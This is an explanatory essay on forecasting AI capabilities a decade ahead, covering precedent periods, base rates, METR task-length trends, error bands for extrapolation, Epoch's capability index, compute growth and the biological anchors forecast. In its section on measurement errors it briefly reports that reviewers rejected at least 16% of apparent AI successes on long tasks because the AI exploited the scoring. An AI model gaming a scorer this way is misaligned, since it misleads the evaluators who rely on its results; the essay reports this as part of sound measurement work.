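# Forecasting AI ten years ahead from past precedents

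## What does it mean to forecast AI from precedents?

Forecasting AI from precedents means using past events and rates of change as evidence about what AI systems will be able to do later. A precedent is any earlier episode or period that a forecaster uses as a guide. It may come from AI, such as the years since 2016, or from another technology, such as the slow spread of electric motors through factories. The forecast horizon is the number of years between making a forecast and the date it concerns, so a forecast made in 2026 about 2036 has a horizon of ten years.

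Suppose in December 2026 someone asks a forecaster what AI will be able to do in 2036. An obvious method is to see how much AI changed over an earlier ten-year period and expect about as much change again. The answer then depends heavily on which period the forecaster picks.

The decade from 2016 to 2026 is one example. In February 2016 the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle closed a contest to build software that could answer multiple-choice science questions written for eighth-graders. Some 780 teams entered. *Moving Beyond the Turing Test with the Allen AI Science Challenge* (Schoenick, Clark and colleagues, 2016) reported that the best program got 59.31% right, compared with 25% for guessing and about 41% for a plain search of Wikipedia. Andrew Ng was then running an AI team of some 1,200 people at the Chinese company Baidu, and was not a pessimist about AI. That November, in *What Artificial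 Intelligence Can and Can’t Do Right Now* (2016), he offered executives a rule of thumb: if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI can probably automate it now or soon.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers that dates from 1859. He found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. It runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checkers. But in the same month the research group Epoch AI gave six leading models real tasks from its own office, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none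 met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. Even so, a forecaster who expects the next ten years to bring as much change as the last ten should expect AI in 2036 to do things that look absurd today.

The change from 2006 to 2016 suggests a more modest forecast. *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* lists the successes of that period: five teams finished a US military race for driverless vehicles in 2005, just before the decade began, IBM's Watson won the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011, and Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016. Apple, Amazon and others also began selling voice assistants. These were real advances, but each game-playing system played only one game. A forecaster in 2016 who expected another decade of similar progress would have greatly underestimated what happened.

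A forecaster could instead average progress over every decade since 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College gave the field its name. The last ten years then count for one-seventh of the record, alongside long stretches in which funders lost interest. According to *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025), the economist Robin Hanson tried something similar in 2012. He asked AI experts how far the field had moved towards human-level ability in the previous twenty years, then assumed the same pace would continue, which gave a result of a century or longer. For instance, if the field covers a tenth of the distance in twenty years, the whole distance takes two hundred years.

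Each of these choices is defensible. The recent decade shares its methods and companies with the present, while the long record is less affected by one unusual run of years. But the choices lead to incompatible forecasts for 2036, and the forecaster can't use the arithmetic to decide which to prefer.

### Two uses of the past

Forecasters use the past in two different ways. They extend a measured series, which is called trend extrapolation, or they reason from an earlier episode, which may have no numerical data.

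For AI the most discussed series comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It then runs an AI on the same tasks and fits a curve for how the AI's chance of success falls as the human time rises. The point where the curve crosses 50% is the AI's task length. A task length of two hours thus means that the AI succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that this is a measure of difficulty, and that it is not how long the AI can work alone. (METR's own name for the measure is "time horizon", which is easy to confuse with the forecast horizon.)

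METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the doubling time of task length at about seven months over 2019 to 2025. To extrapolate, a forecaster needs only a starting value and a rate, but the rate still depends on the period chosen. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, estimates that task length grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year since. Over ten years, the older rate would multiply task length by about 59,000 and the newer one by about ten billion.

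The 2016 science contest shows the other use. All three winners said that deeper reasoning about meaning would be the key to scoring 80% or higher. *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (2019) reports that three and a half years later the Allen Institute's own system, Aristo, scored above 83% on multiple-choice questions from New York's twelfth-grade science exam, building on language models developed since the contest. A forecaster looking ahead to 2036 might conclude that AI can pass a test within a few years of the best systems failing it, perhaps using a method that the leading competitors at the time would not have predicted.

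Applying that lesson to a new case requires an argument that the new case resembles the old one. In late 2026, AI is still bad at some tasks, such as designing evaluations of AI. METR asked models to design new ones, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This weakness may differ from AI's weakness at school science in 2016, because a science exam has an answer key and a good research design does not. Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics came from training that rewards answers a computer can check. The two weaknesses may still be similar enough for the lesson to apply.

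Erdil thinks extrapolation works best for the rate of progress on tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level, and poorly for tasks it cannot do at all. As evidence, Erdil points to a table in Ng's article of what AI could do in 2016, which omits programming, mathematics, image generation and question answering, all of them prominent by 2025. The table is somewhat weaker evidence about the field as a whole, since the Allen Institute was already running a contest in question answering. Some researchers knew which abilities were missing but had no way to say when AI would gain them.

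### Classes of cases

One past case is weak evidence, so forecasters look for several. Suppose a forecaster lists twenty tests on which the best AI once scored below 60%, and finds that on twelve of them a later system passed 80% within four years. The twenty tests are a reference class, the set of past cases the forecaster treats as similar to the new one. The base rate is the share of those cases in which the outcome occurred, here twelve in twenty, or 60%. It depends on which cases the forecaster includes. If six of the twenty tests had no answer key, and none of those six was among the twelve, then the base rate is twelve in fourteen for tests with a key and zero in six for tests without one.

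Someone who starts from the 60% and applies it to a new test is taking the outside view, which means forecasting from the record of similar cases. Taking the inside view means reasoning from the details of the case itself, such as the skills the test requires, the available training data, and which methods look promising.

Erdil gives an ambitious example of an inside view by estimating the chance of human-level AI by 2030. The human brain shows that some algorithm can do what people do, and the open question is how much computation it will take to find an equally good one. Erdil assumes that the amount lies between what developers have used so far, perhaps 10^26 to 10^30 operations, and 10^45, an upper limit on what evolution could have used, with every power of ten equally likely. If the total computation used grows a thousandfold by 2030, developers will cover three of the remaining fifteen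 to nineteen powers of ten, which gives a chance of up to 3/15, or 20%. Erdil halves this to allow for the model being wrong and arrives at 10%. The calculation uses no list of past technologies, but no record could confirm its assumption that every power of ten is equally likely.

How the forecaster chose the cases also matters. A convenience sample is a set of cases chosen because they were easy to find or recall, rather than by a rule that gives every case a known chance of selection. If the forecaster had listed the twenty tests from memory, the list would be a convenience sample, and it would probably lean towards tests that became famous when AI beat them. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly collection on the web forum LessWrong, describes itself as a convenience sample. It is useful for finding interesting predictions, but not for working out what share of all AI predictions come true.

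### What AI can do by a date, and when a milestone arrives

A forecast can predict what AI will be able to do in a given year, such as 2036, or when AI will reach a given capability, such as human-level intelligence. Ray Kurzweil made the second kind of forecast in 1999, when he predicted human-level AI in 2029. The roboticist Rodney Brooks makes the first kind in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*. His predictions run to 1 January 2036, and he includes them in a scorecard that he updates every New Year's Day.

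Kurzweil's 2029 is a point forecast, a single value. A distributional forecast spreads probability over many values. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes one for the length of task AI could complete at the end of 2026. Cotra made it in January, when the best measured model stood at about five hours. The median was 24 hours, the 20th percentile about 15 and the 80th about 40. Within two months METR put a newer model at about 12 hours, and Cotra already thought the forecast was too low. By November the figure was about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), although METR had changed its set of tasks by then. As a point forecast, 24 hours was too low. The distribution is more informative because it shows that Cotra gave about a one-in-five chance of 40 hours or more.

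A distribution also connects the two kinds of question. Let X(t) be the task length that AI has reached by time t, and let T be the date on which it first reaches some mark x. So long as AI does not lose an ability once it has it, T falls on or before t exactly when X(t) is at least x, and therefore

P(T ≤ t) = P(X(t) ≥ x).

Cotra's forecast can be read as predicting either the level reached by a given date or the date a given level is reached. Cotra gave an 80% chance of reaching 15 hours by the end of 2026, a 50% chance of reaching 24 hours and a 20% chance of reaching 40 hours, so the end of 2026 was also Cotra's median date for reaching 24 hours.

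For a single milestone, forecasts of a date and of a state both come from one curve, which shows the probability that the milestone has been reached by each year. A forecaster might give AI a 20% chance of running a research project unaided by 2028, 50% by 2031 and 70% by 2036, with the curve levelling off at 90% because it may never happen. The forecast of the state in 2036 is then 70%, and the forecast of the date, taken as the median, is 2031. Headlines reading "AI researchers by 2031" and "a 30% chance of no AI researchers in 2036" would seem to conflict, though both come from the same curve. Another forecaster could share the median of 2031 but give only 55% by 2036, so a median date alone does not answer the ten-year question.

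The ten years in a forecast may also start at a later event rather than when the forecast is made. *2025 in AI predictions* originally gave the date 2035 to a prediction by the research group Forethought of a century's progress within a decade. The compiler corrected the entry after a reader objected that Forethought's decade starts when transformative AI arrives.

Scenarios cause a related confusion. A scenario describes one possible course of events, and if it has no probability attached, readers have to guess how likely its writers thought it was. *AI 2027*, a story by the AI Futures Project about AI systems that speed up their own development, is the best-known recent example of a scenario. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares the story's lengths for tasks on which AI succeeds 80% of the time with OpenAI's records of its own research work, and finds the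 story's lengths 111 times too long. That gap is serious if the story was its writers' central expectation, but it matters much less if the story was one path among several.

### Why ten years is awkward

The EA Forum's *Long-range forecasting* notes that there is no agreed point at which a forecast becomes long-range. But ten years is a common threshold, which Luke Muehlhauser (2019) uses in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*

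Ten years is long enough for trends to break. The growth of task length sped up from threefold to tenfold a year within a series that began only in 2019. In November 2026 METR assessed progress inside Anthropic and estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice their rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the increase, according to the summary of METR's findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. If the finding is even roughly right, AI is now speeding up its own development, which hardly affected the older data. Growth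 may also slow, and *METR Time Horizons* included a forecast that it would do so again in 2026 or 2027.

Ten years is also too long for forecasters to learn quickly from their mistakes. A forecaster can check a six-month prediction and adjust twenty times in a decade, but can do so only once with ten-year predictions, and perhaps four times in a career. Research on forecasting skill has the same problem. Most forecasts in the Good Judgment Project, the psychologist Philip Tetlock's large study of forecasters, looked one to six months ahead, and Muehlhauser concludes that we can learn little from them about horizons of ten years or more.

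Skill at short-range forecasting may even make long-range forecasts worse. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) gives the example of the maxim that things will change more slowly than you think. The maxim works well for questions about the next few months, so forecasters who answer many of them will learn to trust it, but it might be bad advice over ten years. Hindcasting avoids a ten-year wait for results by testing a method on past years, using only the data available before them. It can test a formula fairly, but people are harder to test this way because anyone forecasting 2026 from 2016 data already knows that language models turned out to work.

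## How is a trend turned into a ten-year forecast?

Turning a trend into a forecast takes five steps: choose a measure, take its logarithm, estimate the average yearly change, project that change forward, and put an error band around the result. The first four need only a calculator, but the error band requires a theory of how far trends stray from their past rate. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, offer such a theory and test it by forecasting the past costs of 53 technologies from earlier data. AI is not among the 53, but their formula shows how much a forecast depends on the length of the record behind it, which matters because AI's records are short.

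### From measurements to a straight line

The measure must still track progress at the end of the forecast, and few AI tests last that long. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best systems score near the maximum and further progress no longer shows. Farmer and Lafond instead use costs, such as the price per watt of capacity of solar modules (the panels that turn sunlight into electricity). A price has no maximum score to reach, so it can keep falling for a century.

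The price of solar modules fell by about 10% a year from 1980 to 2013, when it reached $0.82 a watt. A 10% fall takes $10 off a price of $100 but only 10 cents off a price of $1, so a graph of the price flattens out over time. The logarithm of the price falls by roughly 0.10 every year, so its graph is close to a straight line. Forecasters take logarithms so that they can extend steady percentage growth or decline as a straight line.

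The drift is the average yearly change in the logarithm. If y(t) is the logarithm in year t and the record covers m yearly changes, the estimated drift is

μ̂ = (y(t) − y(t−m)) / m.

The drift depends only on the first and last values in the record, because the values in between cancel out when the yearly changes are added together. A forecaster who starts the record in an unusually expensive year will therefore find faster progress than one who starts a year later. To forecast τ years ahead, the forecaster adds τ times the drift to the latest value. For solar modules, the change over ten years is −0.10 × 10 = −1. Since e^−1 is 0.37, the price should fall to 37% of its starting level, or about $0.30 a watt in 2023. This is a median forecast, so the price is equally likely to end up above or below it.

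### Why shocks accumulate

A common alternative is to draw the straight line that best fits all the points and treat each year's distance from it as noise. If a shortage of materials pushes the price of solar modules 15% above the line, a forecaster using this method treats the shock as temporary and expects the price to be back on the line next year. If the forecaster knew the true slope, a ten-year forecast would be as accurate as a one-year forecast.

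Farmer and Lafond instead treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t).

Here μ is the drift and n(t) is a random shock that averages zero. The volatility, K, is the standard deviation of the shocks, which measures their typical size. Each year starts from wherever the last one ended. After the same shortage, the forecaster expects the price to keep falling by 10% a year, but from the higher level. The extra 15% remains unless a later shock cancels it.

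Over ten years there are ten such shocks. Good and bad shocks partly offset each other, so their sum has a standard deviation of √10 times K, or about 3.2K. The equivalent figure for a fitted line would be the same at every horizon. The random walk seems more realistic for technology, since a company that discovers a cheaper process does not forget it the next year. It also gave more accurate forecasts on average in Farmer and Lafond's data, especially at short horizons.

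### How wide the band should be

A forecast from a random walk can go wrong through future shocks, or because the forecaster misjudged the drift. Farmer and Lafond combine both in one formula. If the shocks are independent and follow a normal distribution, the expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated volatility, is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m).

The τ inside the bracket comes from future shocks and would remain even if the forecaster knew the true drift. The τ²/m comes from estimating the drift from only m yearly changes. A mistake in the yearly rate repeats every year, so the resulting error grows in proportion to the horizon τ, and its square in proportion to τ². A longer record makes the mistake smaller. The fraction in front accounts for estimating the volatility from the same few changes.

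For a ten-year forecast based on five yearly changes, the typical error is √(2 × (10 + 20)) = √60, or about 7.7 times the volatility. With fifteen yearly changes, it is about √(1.17 × (10 + 6.7)) = √19.4, or 4.4 times the volatility. Even an endless record would leave a typical error of 3.2 times the volatility, because future shocks can't be predicted from past data.

The two terms in the bracket are equal when the record is as long as the horizon. When the record is shorter, as it is for every ten-year forecast from an AI capability series, most of the expected error comes from not knowing the underlying rate.

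The solar record is much better, with 33 yearly changes and a volatility of 0.15. At ten years the bracket is 10 + 100/33, or 13.0, and its square root is 3.6. The fraction in front is close to one for a record this long, so multiplying by 0.15 gives a standard deviation of 0.54 in the logarithm. A band of two standard deviations either way, which should hold the true price about 95% of the time, runs from about a third of the central forecast to three times it, or $0.10 to $0.89 a watt. The top of the band is above the 2013 price, even though the price had been falling for more than thirty years.

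### The hindcasts

Farmer and Lafond then checked whether real errors grow as the formula implies. For each technology, they took six consecutive years of costs, estimated drift and volatility from the five changes, and forecast every later year for which they had data. They then moved the six-year window forward a year and repeated the process, which produced 6,391 forecasts at horizons of up to twenty years. The technologies ranged from transistors, whose cost fell by about 40% a year, to milk, whose cost fell by 2%. To compare errors across technologies, they divided each error by the technology's volatility.

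The errors grew with the horizon at about the expected rate, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as the formula gives. Farmer and Lafond attribute the difference to autocorrelation, a tendency for good years to follow good years and bad years to follow bad. They replace the independent shock with

n(t) = v(t) + θ × v(t−1),

where v(t) is this year's new shock and θ is the share of last year's that carries over. Shocks that come in runs cancel less, so errors build up faster. With θ = 0.63 the expected errors match the real ones well at almost every horizon. Over long horizons this value multiplies the squared error by about 1.9 and widens the band by nearly 40%.

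For solar modules, the standard deviation at ten years rises from 0.54 to 0.73, and the band becomes $0.07 to $1.29. With this wider band, the chance that the price would be no lower in 2023 than in 2013 is about 8%. Farmer and Lafond put the same chance for 2030 at about 5%. The chance is lower for 2030 because the expected fall grows in proportion to time, while the band at first widens more slowly.

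The value of 0.63 deserves some suspicion because Farmer and Lafond chose it to reproduce the errors. When they estimated carry-over separately for each technology, the estimates averaged only 0.25, a value their test rejects. So 0.63 may also be compensating for something else, such as drifts that change over time, and they admit that they can't tell whether the random walk is the right description. This matters less to someone who only wants a band of the right width, because the width was right across thousands of forecasts.

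Three other results bear on AI. Technologies that improved faster were also less predictable, and volatility rose by about three-quarters of a point for each extra point in the rate of improvement. Forecasts improved with longer records, up to sixteen yearly changes, the most that Farmer and Lafond could test widely. At the longest horizons, progress was slightly slower than forecast, though up to eleven years the shortfall could be due to chance.

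All of this evidence concerns costs and prices, which Farmer and Lafond collected mainly based on what was available. Most of these have fairly stable units, such as a watt of solar capacity, which was the same in 1980 and 2013, but AI researchers have had to build their own units.

### Epoch's capability scale

One way around saturated tests is to join many of them together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this with 38 benchmarks and 179 AI models, using data from Epoch AI. They assume that each model has a single capability, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The expected score is then

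score = σ(α × (C − D)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models took both tests, much as two currencies that nobody trades directly have an exchange rate through the dollar.

The scale's zero point is the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. OpenAI's GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 1.60, and its GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 2.65. The fitting procedure uses no dates, so it does not force capability to rise steadily with time. Yet the best models did improve along a roughly straight line, at 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). A year's improvement is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

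Taking a logarithm is unnecessary here, because the scale already turns steady progress into a straight line. Ten years at 0.55 a year adds 5.5 units, or ten steps the size of the one from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. It is hard to say what a system ten such steps better could do. Ho and colleagues offer a translation into METR's task length:

task length in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58).

This equation accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of task length. It converts a gain of 0.55 units a year into a roughly 7.6-fold annual increase in task length, or a doubling about every four months.

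The conversion has worked well over a short period. Starting from GPT-5 and adding 0.55 units a year gives a task length of about 38 hours in November 2026, and the task length measured that month was about a working week. This was partly luck, because METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

Over ten years, the same conversion turns small differences on Epoch's scale into very large differences in task length. An increase of 5.5 units multiplies task length by about 650 million. The two ends of the 95% interval, 4.5 and 6.7 units, multiply it by 16 million and 55 billion, which differ by a factor of more than three thousand.

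The slope may have changed. When Ho and colleagues allowed the line to bend once, the best fit put the bend in April 2024, when the slope rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. This could be a false alarm, because their method also found an acceleration 38% of the time in simulated data that had none. But METR's separate data suggest a similar speed-up in 2024, which makes a false alarm less likely. Progress may have sped up again since October 2025, if METR's assessment of progress inside Anthropic is right.

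Epoch maintains an updated version of the scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses different numbers. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026. That was above the trend for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, as it stood before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Epoch has also changed how it fits the index, and Barry (2026) says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the new method gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. A forecast that extends the trend today should use the new index throughout and not mix its points with the 0.55 units of the older paper.

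### Computing power

Computing power has a more stable unit than capability, since an arithmetic operation is the same in any year. Sarma and colleagues consider it one of the few inputs to AI forecasting with real predictive value, because it follows from the economics of hardware. Bogaart and colleagues estimate that newly added AI computing capacity has doubled every nine months since 2024, or grown about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the amount added each quarter would be about ten thousand times larger in ten years.

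Training compute, the number of operations used to train one AI model, is a separate quantity, because companies also use their chips to run experiments and serve customers. The figures in Ho and colleagues' paper imply a rough growth rate for it. They looked at three generations of Llama, a family of models from Meta. Models within each generation share a training recipe but differ in size, so comparing them shows how much extra compute improves capability. On average, capability rose by 0.168 units for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. They also estimate that better algorithms would add about 0.30 units a year even if compute did not increase.

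If the frontier moves by 0.55 units a year and algorithms account for 0.30 of that, compute accounts for the other 0.25. Dividing 0.25 by 0.168 gives about 1.5, and e^1.5 is about 4.5, so training compute would have to grow about 4.5-fold a year. Using the three Llama generations one at a time gives values between 3.5 and 4.3. The estimate depends on Llama being typical of the field, and the three generations give widely different rates of algorithmic improvement.

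Fourfold annual growth multiplies training compute by about a million in ten years. A forecaster can check this against the growth of the world's total AI computing capacity. If capacity grows 2.5-fold a year and the largest training run grows fourfold, then by 2036 a run of the same duration would take up about 110 times as large a share of the world's AI chips as it does today. That is possible only if the largest run now uses less than 1% of them. Each trend looks reasonable on its own, but they may not both be able to continue for a decade.

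### METR's task length

In METR's fitted curve, a model's chance of success on a task that takes a skilled person t minutes is

σ(β × (log h − log t)),

where h is the task length and β describes how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. On METR's current set of tasks, GPT-4 had a task length of about 3.5 minutes in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 about twelve hours a year later. Demanding 80% success in place of 50% lowers the figure for Opus 4.6 to roughly an hour.

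The growth rate depends on where the series starts. In January 2026 METR reported a doubling time of 196 days for the series starting in 2019, 131 days for the one starting in 2023 and 89 days for the one starting in 2024. By October the figure for the series starting in 2023 was 129 days, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. A November update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer tasks. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

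Longer records gave better forecasts for the 53 technologies, but so far they have given worse ones for AI. A forecaster who applied the seven-month doubling time from METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour time horizon would have expected about eight hours by November 2026. A four-month doubling time would have given 38 hours, very close to the working week that METR found. But in early 2025 there was little evidence for the faster rate. The essay *METR time horizons now 10x year* points out that it rested on six data points. Cotra had the same doubt when forecasting a median of 24 hours for the end of 2026. The rate since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours, and Cotra added a few more in case the faster rate was real.

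Forecasters also have to choose the shape of the curve. METR found that exponential growth fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. A curve that levels off is harder to rule out because it looks like an exponential in its early years, when small changes in the data produce very different estimates of its ceiling.

### Errors in the level and in the slope

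METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that task-length estimates are often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, mostly because they depend on which tasks are in the set. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cuts the estimate for Opus 4.6 from twelve hours to seven. Metavert notes that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours because the AI had exploited the scoring.

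These errors matter less to a ten-year forecast than their size suggests. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in those times could move task length by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. If the doubling time is seven months, a factor of 2.3 equals about eight months of progress, so the task length forecast for 2036 would instead be reached some time in 2035 or 2037. Lengthening the doubling time by 10% has a larger effect, cutting ten-year growth from 145,000-fold to 49,000-fold.

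A fault in the measure that varies along the scale would be more serious, because it would distort the slope. For example, METR may have hired more skilled people for the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler raises this possibility, which can't be checked with METR's public data. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reports another such fault. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

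This could explain some of the rapid growth in task length between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which crossed the easy stretch, but not the growth from one hour to twelve hours over the following year.

### What ten years of doubling would mean

The table starts from a task length of 40 hours in late 2026 and counts a working year as 2,000 hours.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in ten years | Task length in 2036 |
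|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3-fold | 145,000-fold | 2,900 working years |
| 129 days | 7.1-fold | 330 million-fold | 6.7 million working years |
| 4 months | 8-fold | 1.1 billion-fold | 21 million working years |
| 89 days | 17-fold | 2.3 trillion-fold | 45 billion working years |

Over ten years, even rounding the doubling time matters. METR describes 196 days as seven months, but using exactly 196 days gives growth of about 407,000-fold, nearly three times the figure in the first row.

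These task lengths can't be measured. METR defines a task as a coherent piece of work that nobody could easily split into independent parts, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a thousand-hour task. A task of 2,900 working years would be something like a major research programme, and no one could time a person doing it. METR's data cover only much shorter tasks. In January 2026 it had 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had timed people on only five of them. In May it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

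If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months, it reaches a working year in early 2030 and a forty-year career in 2033. If it doubles every four months, it reaches those lengths in late 2028 and mid-2030. The choice of doubling time therefore changes the date when AI can do a career's worth of connected work by about three years. It makes almost no difference to what the forecast implies for 2036, because in both cases task length would have stopped limiting AI years earlier, at least for the kind of task METR uses.

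That kind of task is narrow. It consists mostly of self-contained software problems with clear rules for success, and its length is the time taken by people new to the project. Naam extends the comparison with real research work to task lengths derived from Epoch's index. At 80% success, the index-derived lengths are 33 times those for real research work at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. If the gap stayed at 33-fold, real work would lag behind the tests by five doublings, which is 20 months at the faster slope and about three years at the slower one. But Naam finds that the gap is growing. This would mean that real work has a lower drift of its own, and a forecaster would need to measure that drift directly.

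### The error band for AI

METR's interval of 104 to 158 days for the doubling time implies growth of between 9 million-fold and 37 billion-fold over ten years. Even this range is too narrow, because METR's usual method for such intervals does not allow for growth speeding up or slowing down in future. The method draws new samples from METR's tasks and test runs, which shows how much the estimate depends on those. Farmer and Lafond's formula includes future shocks as one of its two terms.

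The series from 2019 to 2026 contains seven yearly changes. For a ten-year forecast, the formula gives 1.5 × (10 + 14.3), or about 36, nearly twice the value for a record of fifteen yearly changes. A forecaster who uses only the data since 2023 has three yearly changes, which makes the formula's denominator zero, so it gives no finite answer.

AI companies release many models a year. Such frequent data help to estimate the volatility of a random walk but add very little to the estimate of its drift, which depends only on where the series starts and ends. Fifty models from three years give hardly more information about the long-run rate than four would, one at each end and two in between.

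There is no good estimate of volatility for task length, but values from the 53 technologies can serve as trial values. Laser diodes had a volatility of 0.29. With seven yearly changes, that gives a two-standard-deviation band of about 17-fold in either direction after ten years. For DNA sequencing, whose cost fell fastest in the set, volatility was 0.83, and the same calculation gives a band of about 3,600-fold. Allowing for autocorrelation and the short record would widen both bands.

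The DNA band runs from 40-fold to 500 million-fold growth, with a central figure of 145,000-fold. Even the lower end puts task length at about 1,600 hours in 2036, which is most of a working year. The band leaves the size of the change almost completely open, but it implies that AI is unlikely to stay near its present level on METR's tasks.

That conclusion depends on AI capability deviating from its trend in roughly the same way as the costs of transistors and polyethylene did. Farmer and Lafond could check their assumption against thousands of past forecasts. A forecaster applying their method to task length would need the data from 2019 to 2024 to estimate the drift, and couldn't check the first ten-year forecast until 2034.

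## Why can a well-measured trend still mislead?

A forecaster can measure a trend accurately and still get the date wrong, because turning the trend into a forecast about AI requires further assumptions. The best-documented example is the biological anchors report, a landmark AI forecast of the early 2020s. Ajeya Cotra drafted it in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. The date it gave as its central estimate is still decades away, but researchers have since measured several of the growth rates it used.

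### How biological anchors work

Cotra was forecasting transformative AI, which she defines in AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) as AI that makes the world economy grow about ten times faster. Annual growth would rise from 2–3% to 20–30%, and the economy would double in less than four years.

The method begins with the amount of computation needed to train such a system. Nobody knows that amount, so Cotra took several guesses, or anchors, from biology. For the most important ones, Cotra started from the computing power of the human brain and estimated how much training a system of that size would need. The answer depends on how far ahead the system must plan, because learning from tasks that last a year takes far more computation than learning from tasks that last a second. The highest anchor is all the computation done by animal nervous systems over evolution, nearly all of it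 in nematode worms. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that Cotra divided 90% of the probability among the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low.

Cotra then projected how much computation developers could use. This depends on how much they spend and how many operations a dollar buys. It also depends on algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same performance with fewer operations. Multiplying all of these together gives effective compute. If training needs R operations, and developers have effective compute E that grows g-fold a year, they reach R after

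log(R/E) / log(g) years.

Cotra used a range of values for R, so the forecast gave a probability for each year. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a median of about 2050 in Cotra's forecast. In 2022, Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* moved the median to about 2040 and raised the chance of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%.

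### The rate that was wrong

Scott Alexander concludes in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026) that the premises of Cotra's forecast were largely right but its date was about twenty years too late. AI did improve mainly through more computation, and companies built the data centres that her spending projections implied. Alexander attributes the error to her estimate of algorithmic progress. She assumed about 30% a year, while later estimates put it at about 200%, or a threefold improvement every year.

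Alexander takes the comparison from John Crox, who checked a later version of the model against Epoch AI data for 2020 to 2025. The table extends both sets of rates over ten years. Its assumed rate for physical computation is the assumed total divided by the assumed algorithmic rate.

| | Assumed growth per year | Measured growth per year | Assumed over ten years | Measured rate over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
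| Physical computation | 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold | 27,000-fold | 370,000-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold | 14-fold | 59,000-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold | 370,000-fold | 20 billion-fold |

The error in algorithmic efficiency is only a factor of 2.3 after one year, which is easy to miss among the other uncertainties, but it grows to a factor of about 4,300 after ten years.

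The effect on the date is smaller, because effective compute was already growing quickly. Alexander puts the gap between the AI of 2020 and the anchors at roughly twelve powers of ten. At the assumed growth rate of 3.6-fold a year, developers would close that gap in about 22 years. Correcting only the algorithmic rate shortens this to 13 years, and correcting the rate for physical computation as well shortens it to 12. Cotra's own date was later than this simple division gives, partly because the report assumed that spending growth would level off. When Crox put the measured rates into the later model, it gave a date of 2030.

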